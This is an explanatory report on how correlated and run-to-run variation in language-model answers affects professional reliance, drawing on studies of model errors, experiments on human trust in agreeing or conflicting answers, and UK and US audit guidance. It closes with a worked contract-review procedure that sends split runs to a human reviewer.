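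Real models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. So two leading models, the natural choice for a careful firm, may catch fewer of each other's mistakes than their separate scores suggest.

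The pattern also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. This average overstates agreement if it includes questions that only one model missed, because those count as 100% agreement. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

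Majority voting comfortably beat the average model, which scored only about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is a little too strong. Voting would have helped a lawyer who did not know which model was best for Colombian law, but a lawyer who did know would have done better using that model alone, because weaker models could outvote it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models contains. The formula divides the number of models, *k*, by a penalty for the average correlation between their errors, *φ*:

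$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models would never raise that number to 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

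By the same formula, repeated runs of one model amount to fewer independent votes. If the correlation between two runs' errors across a set of questions were 0.9, ten runs would count as only 1.1 independent votes. This is consistent with the earlier assumption of independence, because the runs don't affect one another but share the model's biases, like repeated tosses of a bent coin.

A vote among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found only 17 problems, 5.2% of the set, that no model solved. The correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%, so a firm that had measured only how often two models fail together would have underestimated how often every model in a large panel fails. On graduate-level science questions, shared failure reached 12.7% when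 the models had to write an answer, as professionals usually ask them to. It was less common when the models could choose from a list, perhaps partly because a weak model can guess the right letter.

Using a second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using two methods that infer a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. Mixing families lowered the correlation between errors under both methods. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under the other. Choosing a more accurate second model would often help more than choosing one that differs more from the first.

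They also describe a check that needs neither a second company nor an answer key. The user asks the model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that a payment was above the approval limit and that it was not. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes the check, and those errors are the hardest to find by any kind of repetition.

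### How many runs to pay for

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, although software can send them at the same time without making the user wait longer. The first few runs provide most of the accuracy gained by voting, so Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten runs instead of 40.

Stopping as soon as the result is settled saves more runs. In a vote among three runs with two possible answers, the third run matters only if the first two differ. If the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the first two differ in 18% of cases, so the vote takes 2.18 runs on average and always gives the same result as running all three. Ding simulated a similar rule on the stored answers and cut the average from 50 runs to 19.8 with no increase in errors.

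How many runs a user needs depends on what they want to find out. Two or three will often reveal that an answer is close to a coin toss. Catching a dangerous drug dose that appears in one run out of 20 takes 59 runs for a 95% chance, and looking the dose up would usually be quicker. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how steady an answer is. If nine of them agree, the share of all runs that would give that answer could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

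Even a second run may be poor value when a recent model is choosing among a few fixed labels. In the contract test, repeating a request to Gemini 3.5 Flash exposed none of its errors. Checking the label against the contract would be a better use of the money.

### Comparing long documents

Two ten-page memos are harder to compare than two drug doses, because they can agree on the conclusion and differ on dozens of smaller points. In *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, a model made 40 separate decisions about each of eight children, covering problems in how they walked and types of surgery to consider. The study compared its three runs decision by decision. If two runs agreed on each decision 98% of the time, and the decisions varied independently, the runs would agree on all 40 for only 45% of children. Calling the other 55% of reports inconsistent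 would be accurate but not much use to a surgeon.

A memo has no such ready-made list. Software also cannot sort whole memos by meaning, because two memos imply each other only if they make exactly the same points. A memo with one extra fact would form its own group, so ten memos would usually get the maximum entropy of 2.30 whether or not they contradicted one another.

Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem with short biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 wrote. A rewritten sentence might describe the person's career when the original had described their family. So they used software to break the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they measured how closely the new answers and the original claim agreed in meaning. This identified false claims better than asking the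 model whether each claim was likely to be true.

For a memo with 40 claims, the method would need at least 120 more answers, plus the comparisons between them. It would also treat the claims separately, although in legal analysis one point often depends on another.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because the method tests only the claims a document makes. If a memo leaves out the controlling case, it contains no claim about that case to turn into a question. A lawyer might find the omission by generating several memos and listing the authorities that only some of them cite, but this would not reveal a case that the model never cites.

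## Experiments on showing people several answers

People who see several AI answers to one question tend to trust the AI more when the answers match and less when they conflict. In most experiments, seeing several answers changed how willing people were to follow the AI's advice but did not make them much better at telling good advice from bad. Nearly all the participants were students or paid online volunteers, not professionals at work.

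### Ten answers instead of one

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) ran the experiment closest to ordinary repeated asking, reported in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. They recruited only 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students. Each participant considered one question, such as who invented the light bulb or how an engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. In varying order, they read one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences marked in matching colours. The colouring method came from *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* by Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), who had tried it with 24 people.

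After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the AI and how human it seemed. Their ratings did not differ significantly between displays, though a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Reading ten answers should take more effort than reading one, so the similar workload scores may mean that participants skimmed, as Swoopes and colleagues suggest.

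In the interviews, several participants said they checked the answers against one another. One said that a single answer would have been easier to trust, but that several different ones showed the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took differing answers about the light bulb as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable". A third liked having more answers because there would always be something to approve of, which suggests a risk that people will pick whichever answer they already preferred.

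Matching answers reassured people, sometimes too much. One participant said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google".

A logic puzzle in the same study shows how this could go wrong. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The correct answer is Clarissa, the only one with an elder brother. Of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper, eight name Keira first and two name Clarissa, so anyone who went by the most common answer would have been wrong. A careful reader might still have spotted the mistake, because some of the eight contradict themselves, and one starts with Keira and ends with Clarissa.

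### Passages that conflict

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that showed people fewer answers. The 252 participants, in the US and UK, first answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three passages adapted from ChatGPT's answers, each naming either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. Finally, they answered three questions, including the original one, and rated the AI's ability.

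Conflicting passages lowered ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16 on the paper's standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). Some participants said they could no longer trust the AI, while others still found its reasoning sound.

Lee and colleagues also report that conflict improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weak. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. The improvement appeared only after statistical adjustment, and when the groups were analysed separately, it appeared with two passages but not with three. The adjustment included the share of passages that were correct. But passages that name two different countries must include a right one and a wrong one, so that share already determines whether they conflict. This makes it hard to separate any benefit of conflict from the benefit of having seen a right answer.

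The figures on how often people changed their minds are easier to interpret. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of the passages they saw.

| What people read | Wrong at first, switched to the right answer | Right at first, switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two matching passages | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three matching passages | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
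| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

About 90% of people switched to the majority answer when all three passages matched, compared with about 70% when one disagreed. The drop was similar whether the majority was right or wrong. The disagreement therefore made people more likely to keep their first answer, but it did not help them work out which passage to believe. The groups were small, but the pattern is clear enough.

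Many participants seem to have followed the majority. Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, which would be a poor way to choose in legal work. In the appeals test, a legal expert found nothing unsound in pairs of answers that reached opposite conclusions.

Lee and colleagues suggest that products should show two answers unless the model is right more than about 90% of the time. Their argument for showing two answers rather than three depends largely on the comprehension result, so it needs better evidence.

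### Panels of AI advisers

In the main experiment of *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers with 260 people. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. For each one, they made an initial prediction, saw the advice and then gave a final answer.

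Each of these advisers was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, not a repeated run of a language model. GPT-4o wrote only the explanations. Every tree was right on 70% of the cases, but the trees made different mistakes.

People gave better final answers with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers gave no further improvement. The gain from three doesn't necessarily mean people judged the advice more skilfully, because a majority of three partly independent advisers is usually right more often than one adviser.

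The table shows what people with three advisers did when their own first prediction differed from the majority's.

| Task | Advisers | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All agreed | 90% | 21% |
| Income | One disagreed | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | All agreed | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | One disagreed | 31% | 75% |
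| Dating | All agreed | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | One disagreed | 37% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser protected people from bad advice but also made them reject good advice, much as a conflicting passage did in the Nobel experiment. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved people's accuracy compared with before the advice, but a three-to-two split did not improve it significantly. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

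### When agreement is no guide

Trusting a unanimous panel can be sensible, because unanimous advice is often more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) made unanimous advice no more accurate than divided advice, to see whether people would still treat agreement as a reason for trust.

The researchers asked GPT-5.1 whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. It judged each car once from photographs, once from written specifications, and once from both together. All 240 participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed.

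People who saw the partial verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7%, against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). The extra trust came from cases where the partial verdicts agreed. Showing people that the verdicts disagreed did not change their decisions.

Overall, seeing the partial verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gain depended on the AI being right most of the time. If it had been right only half the time and people's behaviour had shifted by the same amounts, their accuracy would have fallen by 0.6 points.

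These verdicts could also disagree without either being wrong, since a car can look good in photographs and have a high mileage. Opposite answers to identical requests can't be explained this way, so people might react to them more strongly.

### Contradictions within one answer

A single answer can also contain statements that conflict. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and people accepted it in nine of those. The participants then tried the same questions again, using follow-up requests such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", and changed their final answer in only three of 47 attempts.

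Some participants became more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer, although repeated answers aren't independent when the model can read its earlier ones in the chat. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006. After asking more questions, the participant reached the right answer.

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, with the plan published in advance. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult two-choice questions, each with an answer from "Theta", the fictitious AI system also used in the study of videos about AI. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

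| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without links, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. (Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test.)

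Contradictions made explanations for wrong answers less persuasive, but people still usually agreed with the answers. They agreed 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it was contradictory, so their accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.3%.

This result rests on little evidence, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions arose when ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The researchers did not assign them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment cannot show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

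Readers could also work out the right answer from each of the three contradictions. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes the true share about half. When a second run reaches the opposite legal conclusion, readers usually can't tell from the two answers which one is right.

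Links to sources had the most useful effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When there was no explanation, links raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which links from AI systems don't always do. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

### A score instead of the full answers

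A product could show one answer with a score, such as "8 of 10 runs agreed", so that users don't have to read all ten. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested related displays on 192 people answering difficult medical questions with AI help. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A comparison group saw no scores.

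None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step reduced people's confidence in their own answers but made them less likely to search the web or check links. If a hospital added such scores to encourage checking, its staff could check less.

The scores came from the model's own estimates of its uncertainty or from the probabilities of individual tokens, not from agreement between runs. People might find "8 of 10 runs agreed" easier to understand than a percentage the model gives itself, but they might also mistake it for an 80% chance of being right.

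A high agreement rate can also mislead people about the reasoning behind an answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical decisions and found that the more consistently a model repeated an answer, the lower its reasoning scored for faithfulness.

### How far the results apply to professionals

When several answers agree, people find them more persuasive, whether or not they are right. This is the finding most likely to carry over to professional work. The experiments found it with income predictions and used-car prices, in two countries and with two kinds of AI, and ten matching answers would probably reassure a lawyer too. As in the contract test, recent models often repeat both their right and their wrong answers when choosing from a few options, so people shown repeated runs would mostly see agreement.

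The results on conflicting answers are harder to apply to professionals. Most participants were answering questions they knew little about, and Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded car dealers and professional appraisers. A kidney specialist who saw two very different antibiotic doses might recognise the dangerous one, whereas most people could only guess.

Expertise may help less when the question calls for judgement. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians scored and ranked medical case analyses written by language models and by other doctors. Agreement among the physicians varied considerably from case to case. If doctors cannot agree on which analysis is best, showing them several may not lead them to the same decision or to the right one.

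The experiments may also understate the value of seeing a conflict, because most of them made people choose between two answers. A lawyer who sees a model reach opposite conclusions about a non-compete clause can read the cases, ask a colleague or tell the client that the law is unsettled. Any of these could be a good response, even if the lawyer cannot tell which answer is right.

Low stakes could affect the results in either direction. A volunteer faces no consequences for a mistake about Nobel prizes, while an auditor who signs off a wrong figure may have to defend it to an inspector, and so might read conflicting answers more carefully. But auditors also work to deadlines, whereas Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car.

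The researchers supplied every answer in the controlled experiments, so they could measure how people react to variation once they see it, but not whether a busy professional would ask a second time or open a panel of extra answers.

### An experiment with professionals

A better test would give practising lawyers realistic questions from their own field. Independent experts would settle the correct answers in advance, and the researchers would run a current model ten times on each question. One group would see a single answer, a second would also see how many of the ten runs reached the same conclusion, and a third would see two full answers, with opposite conclusions whenever the runs had produced them.

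Every group would need the same amount of time and access to a legal database. Otherwise, people shown extra answers might do better because they spent longer on the question. Equal time would also show whether reading a second answer is more useful than spending those minutes on the sources. The results with links give some reason to doubt that it is.

The researchers would record whether the lawyers reached the right conclusion, what they looked up and whether they flagged the question as open. They would have to report results separately for questions the model always got right, always got wrong or answered inconsistently. Showing several answers could help lawyers when the answers vary but still do harm overall by making them more confident when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

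The experiment could be of moderate size. If lawyers normally accepted 60% of the model's wrong answers and a display cut this to 50%, the researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifty lawyers per group could provide these by judging eight wrong answers each, although the researchers would need somewhat more decisions because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. Trials with professionals are feasible. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues on automation bias among physicians who used a language model for diagnosis.

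The mix of questions would matter as much as the number of lawyers. If half the questions produced conflicting answers, the lawyers would soon learn to look for conflict, and the display might seem more useful than it would be in an office where the model gives conflicting answers to one question in 50.

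## Procedures for catching disagreement in professional work

The UK's audit regulator suggests having a model attempt a task several times and a reviewer choose or combine the results. It leaves the number of attempts to the audit firm and does not explain what to do with the unused answers. A firm that wants to detect when a model's answers differ therefore has to add its own rules.

### What the UK regulator advises

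The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, wrote its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms. The guidance lists five things that can be wrong with a model's output: invented information, missing information, distorted meaning, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. An output is inconsistent if it contradicts itself or is "inconsistent with prior outputs without justification".

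A new answer is justified if, for example, the client has sent an amended contract. If nothing has changed, a different conclusion is a defect under this definition, but the same conclusion in different words presumably is not.

The FRC's account of the causes is less complete. It attributes all five defects to the limits of language models: they do not understand meaning, they depend on their training data, they can learn only so many patterns, and they can process only so much text and use only so much computing power at once. The list omits the random choice of tokens, which causes much of the variation between runs, so a firm that relied on the list alone might expect shorter documents to fix the problem. Elsewhere the FRC does call models "inherently probabilistic" and suggests choosing a suitable temperature, but users can no longer set the temperature on many of the newest commercial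 models.

The FRC's safeguards fall into four groups: the design of the tool, tests before release, training and rules for staff, and human review. How much of each to use is a matter of professional judgement, and good test results may justify a lighter review. The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure would still make the audit as a whole safer than the alternative. For example, a tool that reads 5,000 contracts imperfectly might find more problems than a person who reads 50 well.

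### Repeated attempts and fixed rules

One safeguard is to have a second model review the first one's work, or to have the same model review it under different instructions. Another is to have a model attempt the task several times, after which a person or a model picks the best answer or merges them. The FRC reasons that this makes the result less sensitive to the model's randomness, and that using different models gives further protection. (The protection is smaller than it sounds, because models share many of their errors.)

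A consensus check would count the conclusions from several attempts and send any split to a person. Picking the best answer or merging the answers can hide that split. If four attempts conclude that a contract contains a lease and one concludes that it does not, a reviewer who wants the best-written answer could choose either conclusion, and a model that merges all five might leave out the dissent. The FRC recommends fixed rules for when a tool should escalate a problem, so its guidance contains the parts of a consensus check but does not combine them.

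Other fixed rules can check that an answer has the right format, cites its sources, falls within a plausible range and adds up. These rules catch malformed answers, but they miss differences between two well-formed answers unless one of the rules compares them. In the earlier lease example, a plausible-range rule would have passed both estimates of the machine's fair value.

The FRC also advises firms to break large tasks into steps, each with its own prompt, and to leave calculations to ordinary software. Smaller steps give the model one thing to do at a time and give people places to check its work. But a small error in one step can grow in the next, so the FRC tells designers to remove any step they do not need. Having fewer steps should also limit how much variation builds up between runs.

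### Tests, monitoring and updates

A firm may certify a tool before releasing it, which means testing that it works as intended. The FRC assumes that firms will certify a tool for a particular use, such as summarising board minutes, and not for audit work in general. The tests should include ordinary cases, unusual ones and known weaknesses, and should show that the tool "consistently produces outputs that are appropriate". The FRC sets no pass mark and does not specify how often to repeat each test. Repetition matters because individual answers can change between runs even when the overall score stays steady.

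Certification is more useful when the firm controls the prompts, because testers can test a library of prewritten prompts in advance but not those that auditors write later. The FRC therefore suggests that outputs may need more review when staff write their own prompts.

After release, a firm may monitor the quality and consistency of a tool's outputs and certify the tool again. The FRC's reasons for recertifying include an update that materially alters performance, a new use, an observed fault, a change in auditing standards and the passage of time. A firm may not know about an update, however, because a supplier can change a model without changing its listed name. It could check for such changes by running the same set of test contracts every month, several times each, and comparing the results with the previous month's.

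### Advice in the United States

American regulators have been slower to give specific advice. The *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, summarises staff conversations with several companies and with audit firms, mostly large ones. The companies questioned whether a model's output could be audited, partly because it was inconsistent. Some audit firms were writing more specific instructions for users to make answers more consistent and accurate, and others did not allow generative AI in audit procedures. The report does not describe how any of them measured consistency.

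In November 2025 Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said that audit firms needed clear guidance on "model validation, documentation, and quality control", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). A year later, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* still listed technology as a research project. The staff planned guidance on how companies and auditors use what the page calls "super intelligence", but had not issued it. The international standard-setter has also avoided binding rules, choosing after eight round-table meetings to write non-authoritative guidance, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*.

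COSO, a group sponsored by five American accounting and auditing organisations, publishes a widely used framework for internal controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts generative AI, which it describes as "probabilistic, not deterministic", with the software robots covered in COSO's earlier guidance, which follow fixed rules. COSO advises companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation, and suggests comparing the outputs of independent models to detect inconsistency. It also wants companies to control changes to prompts and thresholds as strictly as they control other system settings.

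The American Institute of CPAs published a practice aid for auditors in October 2026. Under the aid, auditors are responsible for their conclusions whatever tools they use, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The partner in charge of an audit should understand each tool, confirm that the firm has approved it and ensure that staff use it correctly.

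Existing documentation rules apply to AI tools. In an article for CalCPA, a society of Californian accountants, Svetlana Gadzhieva writes that noting "AI tool was used" does not satisfy the standard for private-company audits. The auditor must document what the tool did and how they judged its output. Gadzhieva also reports that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to find unusual accounting entries but did not document how they had calibrated it or dealt with false alarms, whether or not its output was correct.

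These demands could discourage repeated runs. Gadzhieva mentions a PCAOB board member's worry that inspectors might ask firms to "turn over every rock", which could make AI procedures costlier to defend than manual ones. A firm that runs a model five times and gets conflicting answers has created a written record of disagreement that an inspector may ask about, while a single run leaves only one answer to defend. Firms will therefore have a reason to run the model only once, unless inspectors treat a properly resolved disagreement as a sign of good work.

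### Courts, and an interface that shows many answers

Courts have concentrated on disclosure, as in *Weber*, and on human checking. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman report in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that several American judges require a person to review anything a model has written for a filing. They found no disclosure of model use in 20 recent filings before Californian judges with such requirements. Even a lawyer who complied might check every citation in a memo and never learn that a second run would have produced the opposite conclusion.

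Nielsen and colleagues blame part of the problem on the chat page, which shows one answer from one model and makes it tedious to collect more. To compare thirty definitions in *Deleon*, Judge Newsom would have had to open thirty chats and read or copy out all the answers. The researchers propose that judges use something like ChainForge, a free research tool that sends a question to several models as many times as the user wants. It saves the questions and answers together in a dated file that another person can open later.

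In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 ten times each whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, which was Newsom's question in *Snell*. One of the two models Newsom had asked was Bard, which Google replaced with Gemini three months before the court published its decision.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
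| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

Each model gave steady answers, but the two disagreed with each other. A judge who repeated the question to either model alone would have been reassured. The result was similar when the researchers set both models to the same temperature.

A table like this works for a yes-or-no question. For longer answers, the group's software finds sentences with similar wording in similar positions and marks them in the same colour. When the researchers repeated the *Deleon* experiment, the thirty answers came to more than 1,800 words. All thirty had a sentence in green that defined restraint as a physical limit on movement, and other colours marked five recurring examples. A second view groups similar sentences and fades the words they share, so the differences stand out.

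The choice of view could matter a good deal in legal work. "The clause is enforceable" and "The clause is not enforceable" share nearly all their words, so the software would probably give them the same colour. A reader who skimmed for matching colours might think the outputs agree. In the view that fades repeated words, the "not" should be easy to spot.

Nielsen and colleagues do not claim that such displays make a model's answers right, and they warn that consistently wrong answers can lead people to doubt correct beliefs. They also suspect that judges will turn to models mainly when a question is hard, as child-protection workers did with a risk-scoring program when they were unsure about a family. If so, judges would see these displays when they are most open to influence.

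### A contract review from start to finish

One of the FRC's two worked examples is a tool that selects contracts for an auditor to test. A model extracts terms that may indicate problems, such as refunds and bonuses, and evaluates the harder ones. Ordinary software turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold. Nobody checks the scores contract by contract, but the model is instructed to request help when its confidence is low.

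That safeguard depends on the model detecting when it is uncertain. The FRC's imaginary firm sensibly tests this with deliberately ambiguous contracts, but a model's answers can vary widely without any indication of doubt, as in the antibiotic test. Disagreement between runs would be a useful second reason to call in a person. The following procedure therefore adds repeated attempts, which neither of the FRC's examples includes. It is an illustration, and the FRC does not prescribe it.

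Suppose an audit client makes packaging machines. It sold one for £600,000, delivered it on 10 December and finished installing it in February. Its financial year ends on 31 December. Sold separately, the machine would cost £540,000 and the installation £60,000. If the machine and installation are separate promises under the accounting rules, the client records £540,000 of revenue this year. If they are one promise, and the customer takes control only when the machine is installed, the client records nothing until February.

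Before the first run, the firm writes the prompt, allows three answers ("separate", "not separate" and "cannot tell"), and sets the number of runs at five. It also decides that a contract goes to a person unless all five runs answer "separate" or all five answer "not separate". Nobody on the audit team can change these settings for a particular contract.

In the extraction step, software divides the contract into numbered clauses, and the model lists those relevant to the question. The model makes this list twice, and the tool keeps every clause that appears in either list. With only one list, any clause the model missed would be absent from all five later runs, which might then agree because they used the same incomplete extract.

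**Arithmetic.** A spreadsheet, rather than the model, divides the price between the machine and the installation and compares the dates with the year end.

**Judgement.** The tool sends the same request five times, each in a new session so that no run has access to another's answer. Each run returns one of the permitted answers, a reason and the clauses it cites. Ordinary software then checks that those clauses exist. If a run cites a clause that doesn't exist, the tool replaces that run with a new one but keeps the faulty answer in the log.

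**Comparison.** In this case the runs split four to one, so the contract goes to a reviewer who knows the revenue rules. The reviewer first reads the extracted clauses and writes down a provisional answer, because people tend to follow a majority once they have seen it. The screen then shows this:

| Run | Answer | Main reason | Clauses cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate | Other companies could install the machine | 4.2 |
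| 2 | Separate | The client also sells machines without installation | 4.2, 6.1 |
| 3 | Not separate | The client must modify the machine to fit the customer's production line | 4.2, 9.3 |
| 4 | Separate | Other companies could install the machine | 4.2 |
| 5 | Separate | The contract prices installation separately | 6.1 |

Clause 9.3, which only the third run cited, is the most useful thing on the screen. The reviewer reads it and asks the client's engineers what they changed. If they only adjusted the height of a conveyor, the majority answer was probably right. If they rebuilt much of the machine on site, the one run that disagreed was probably right, and a majority vote would have put £540,000 of revenue in the wrong year. The reviewer may not run the model again to settle the disagreement, since they would learn nothing about what the engineers did from another five answers.

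The file would then contain:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Documents | The contract as the model received it, and both lists of extracted clauses |
| Request | The full prompt, including any instructions the tool added |
| Model | The exact version that answered, its settings, and the date and time of each run |
| Answers | All five in full, plus any that failed the software's checks |
| Calculation | The spreadsheet with its formulas |
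| Rule | The number of runs and the escalation rule, with the date on which the firm set them |
| Decision | The reviewer's name, provisional answer, final answer, reasons and the engineers' evidence |

An inspector could use this file to follow what happened, but not necessarily to reproduce it, since most hosted models are not guaranteed to give the same answer twice. The FRC lets the firm in its hypothetical example record in the audit file which contracts the tool selected, why, and what the auditor did about them, and keep the rest of the documentation with the central team. The five answers could be kept in either place, as long as the audit file shows that they disagreed.

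The five runs would miss some disagreement. If the model gives the less common answer in 10% of runs, for example, a set of five will include both answers only 41% of the time. A firm might reasonably use more runs for its largest contracts.

Unanimous answers need some checking too, because a model can repeat a mistake. Suppose 180 of 200 contracts get five matching answers, and 18 of those unanimous answers are wrong. A reviewer who reads only the other 20 contracts, where the answers differ, will miss all 18 mistakes, but one who checks 20 of the 180 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

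### Removing variation, recording it and showing it

A firm can try to remove variation, record it, or show it to the person making the decision. These aims are easy to confuse, and achieving one can prevent the firm from achieving another.

A firm could remove variation by using a deterministic server, or by storing the first answer and returning it whenever someone repeats the question. Two colleagues asking about the packaging machine would then get the same answer, but they would not learn about clause 9.3 unless that answer mentioned it. Majority voting also hides the disagreement if the tool displays only the winning answer.

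Recording a single answer, with the exact prompt and model version, may satisfy the rules on documentation. An inspector could see what the model wrote and why the auditor accepted it, but not that one run in five gave the opposite answer.

Showing several answers reveals how much they vary, but it takes longer to read them and leaves no record unless the software saves them. A judge who presses the button for a new answer on a chat page has seen some variation, but someone who appeals the decision may have no way to find that out. A deterministic server with recorded seeds could show the variation and reproduce it later, but few firms run their own models, so most would have to rely on saved answers.

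The record does not work as a check if someone can choose what goes into it. Suppose the packaging company's finance director wants to record the revenue this year, which requires the answer "separate", and the model gives that answer in only 20% of runs. Someone who asks up to ten times has an 89% chance of getting it at least once. The file could then contain a real answer from an approved model, with the correct prompt, version and date, and still mislead the reader because it leaves out the runs that disagreed.

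An auditor who already thinks the promises are separate may, in good faith, regard a contrary answer as a bad run and run the model again. The FRC's suggestion that a reviewer "selects the best output" allows this, because if the other outputs are gone, nobody can tell from the record whether the reviewer chose the output carefully or because it was convenient.

Fixing the number of runs in advance removes much of the opportunity to rerun the tool until it gives a preferred answer. The tool should also number every run automatically, including failed and cancelled ones, so that gaps are visible. Following COSO's advice to treat prompts and thresholds as controlled settings helps prevent someone from rewording the question or relaxing the escalation rule after seeing the runs disagree. The tool's log cannot capture a trial run on a personal chat account. A firm can forbid this kind of unapproved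 use, which COSO calls "shadow AI", but detecting it is harder.

### Evidence that these procedures reduce errors

The FRC explains why each of its safeguards should help but cites no test showing that any of them reduces errors. Accounting Today reports that 64% of auditors in a survey by Caseware, which sells audit software, said professionals should always validate the AI outputs they rely on. Auditors may not act on that belief near a deadline, and the survey doesn't show whether validation works.

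Of these procedures, leaving arithmetic to ordinary software has the strongest case and hardly needs a trial. A spreadsheet that divides £600,000 in a fixed ratio gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect the formula. The result will still be wrong if the model or the client supplies the wrong prices.

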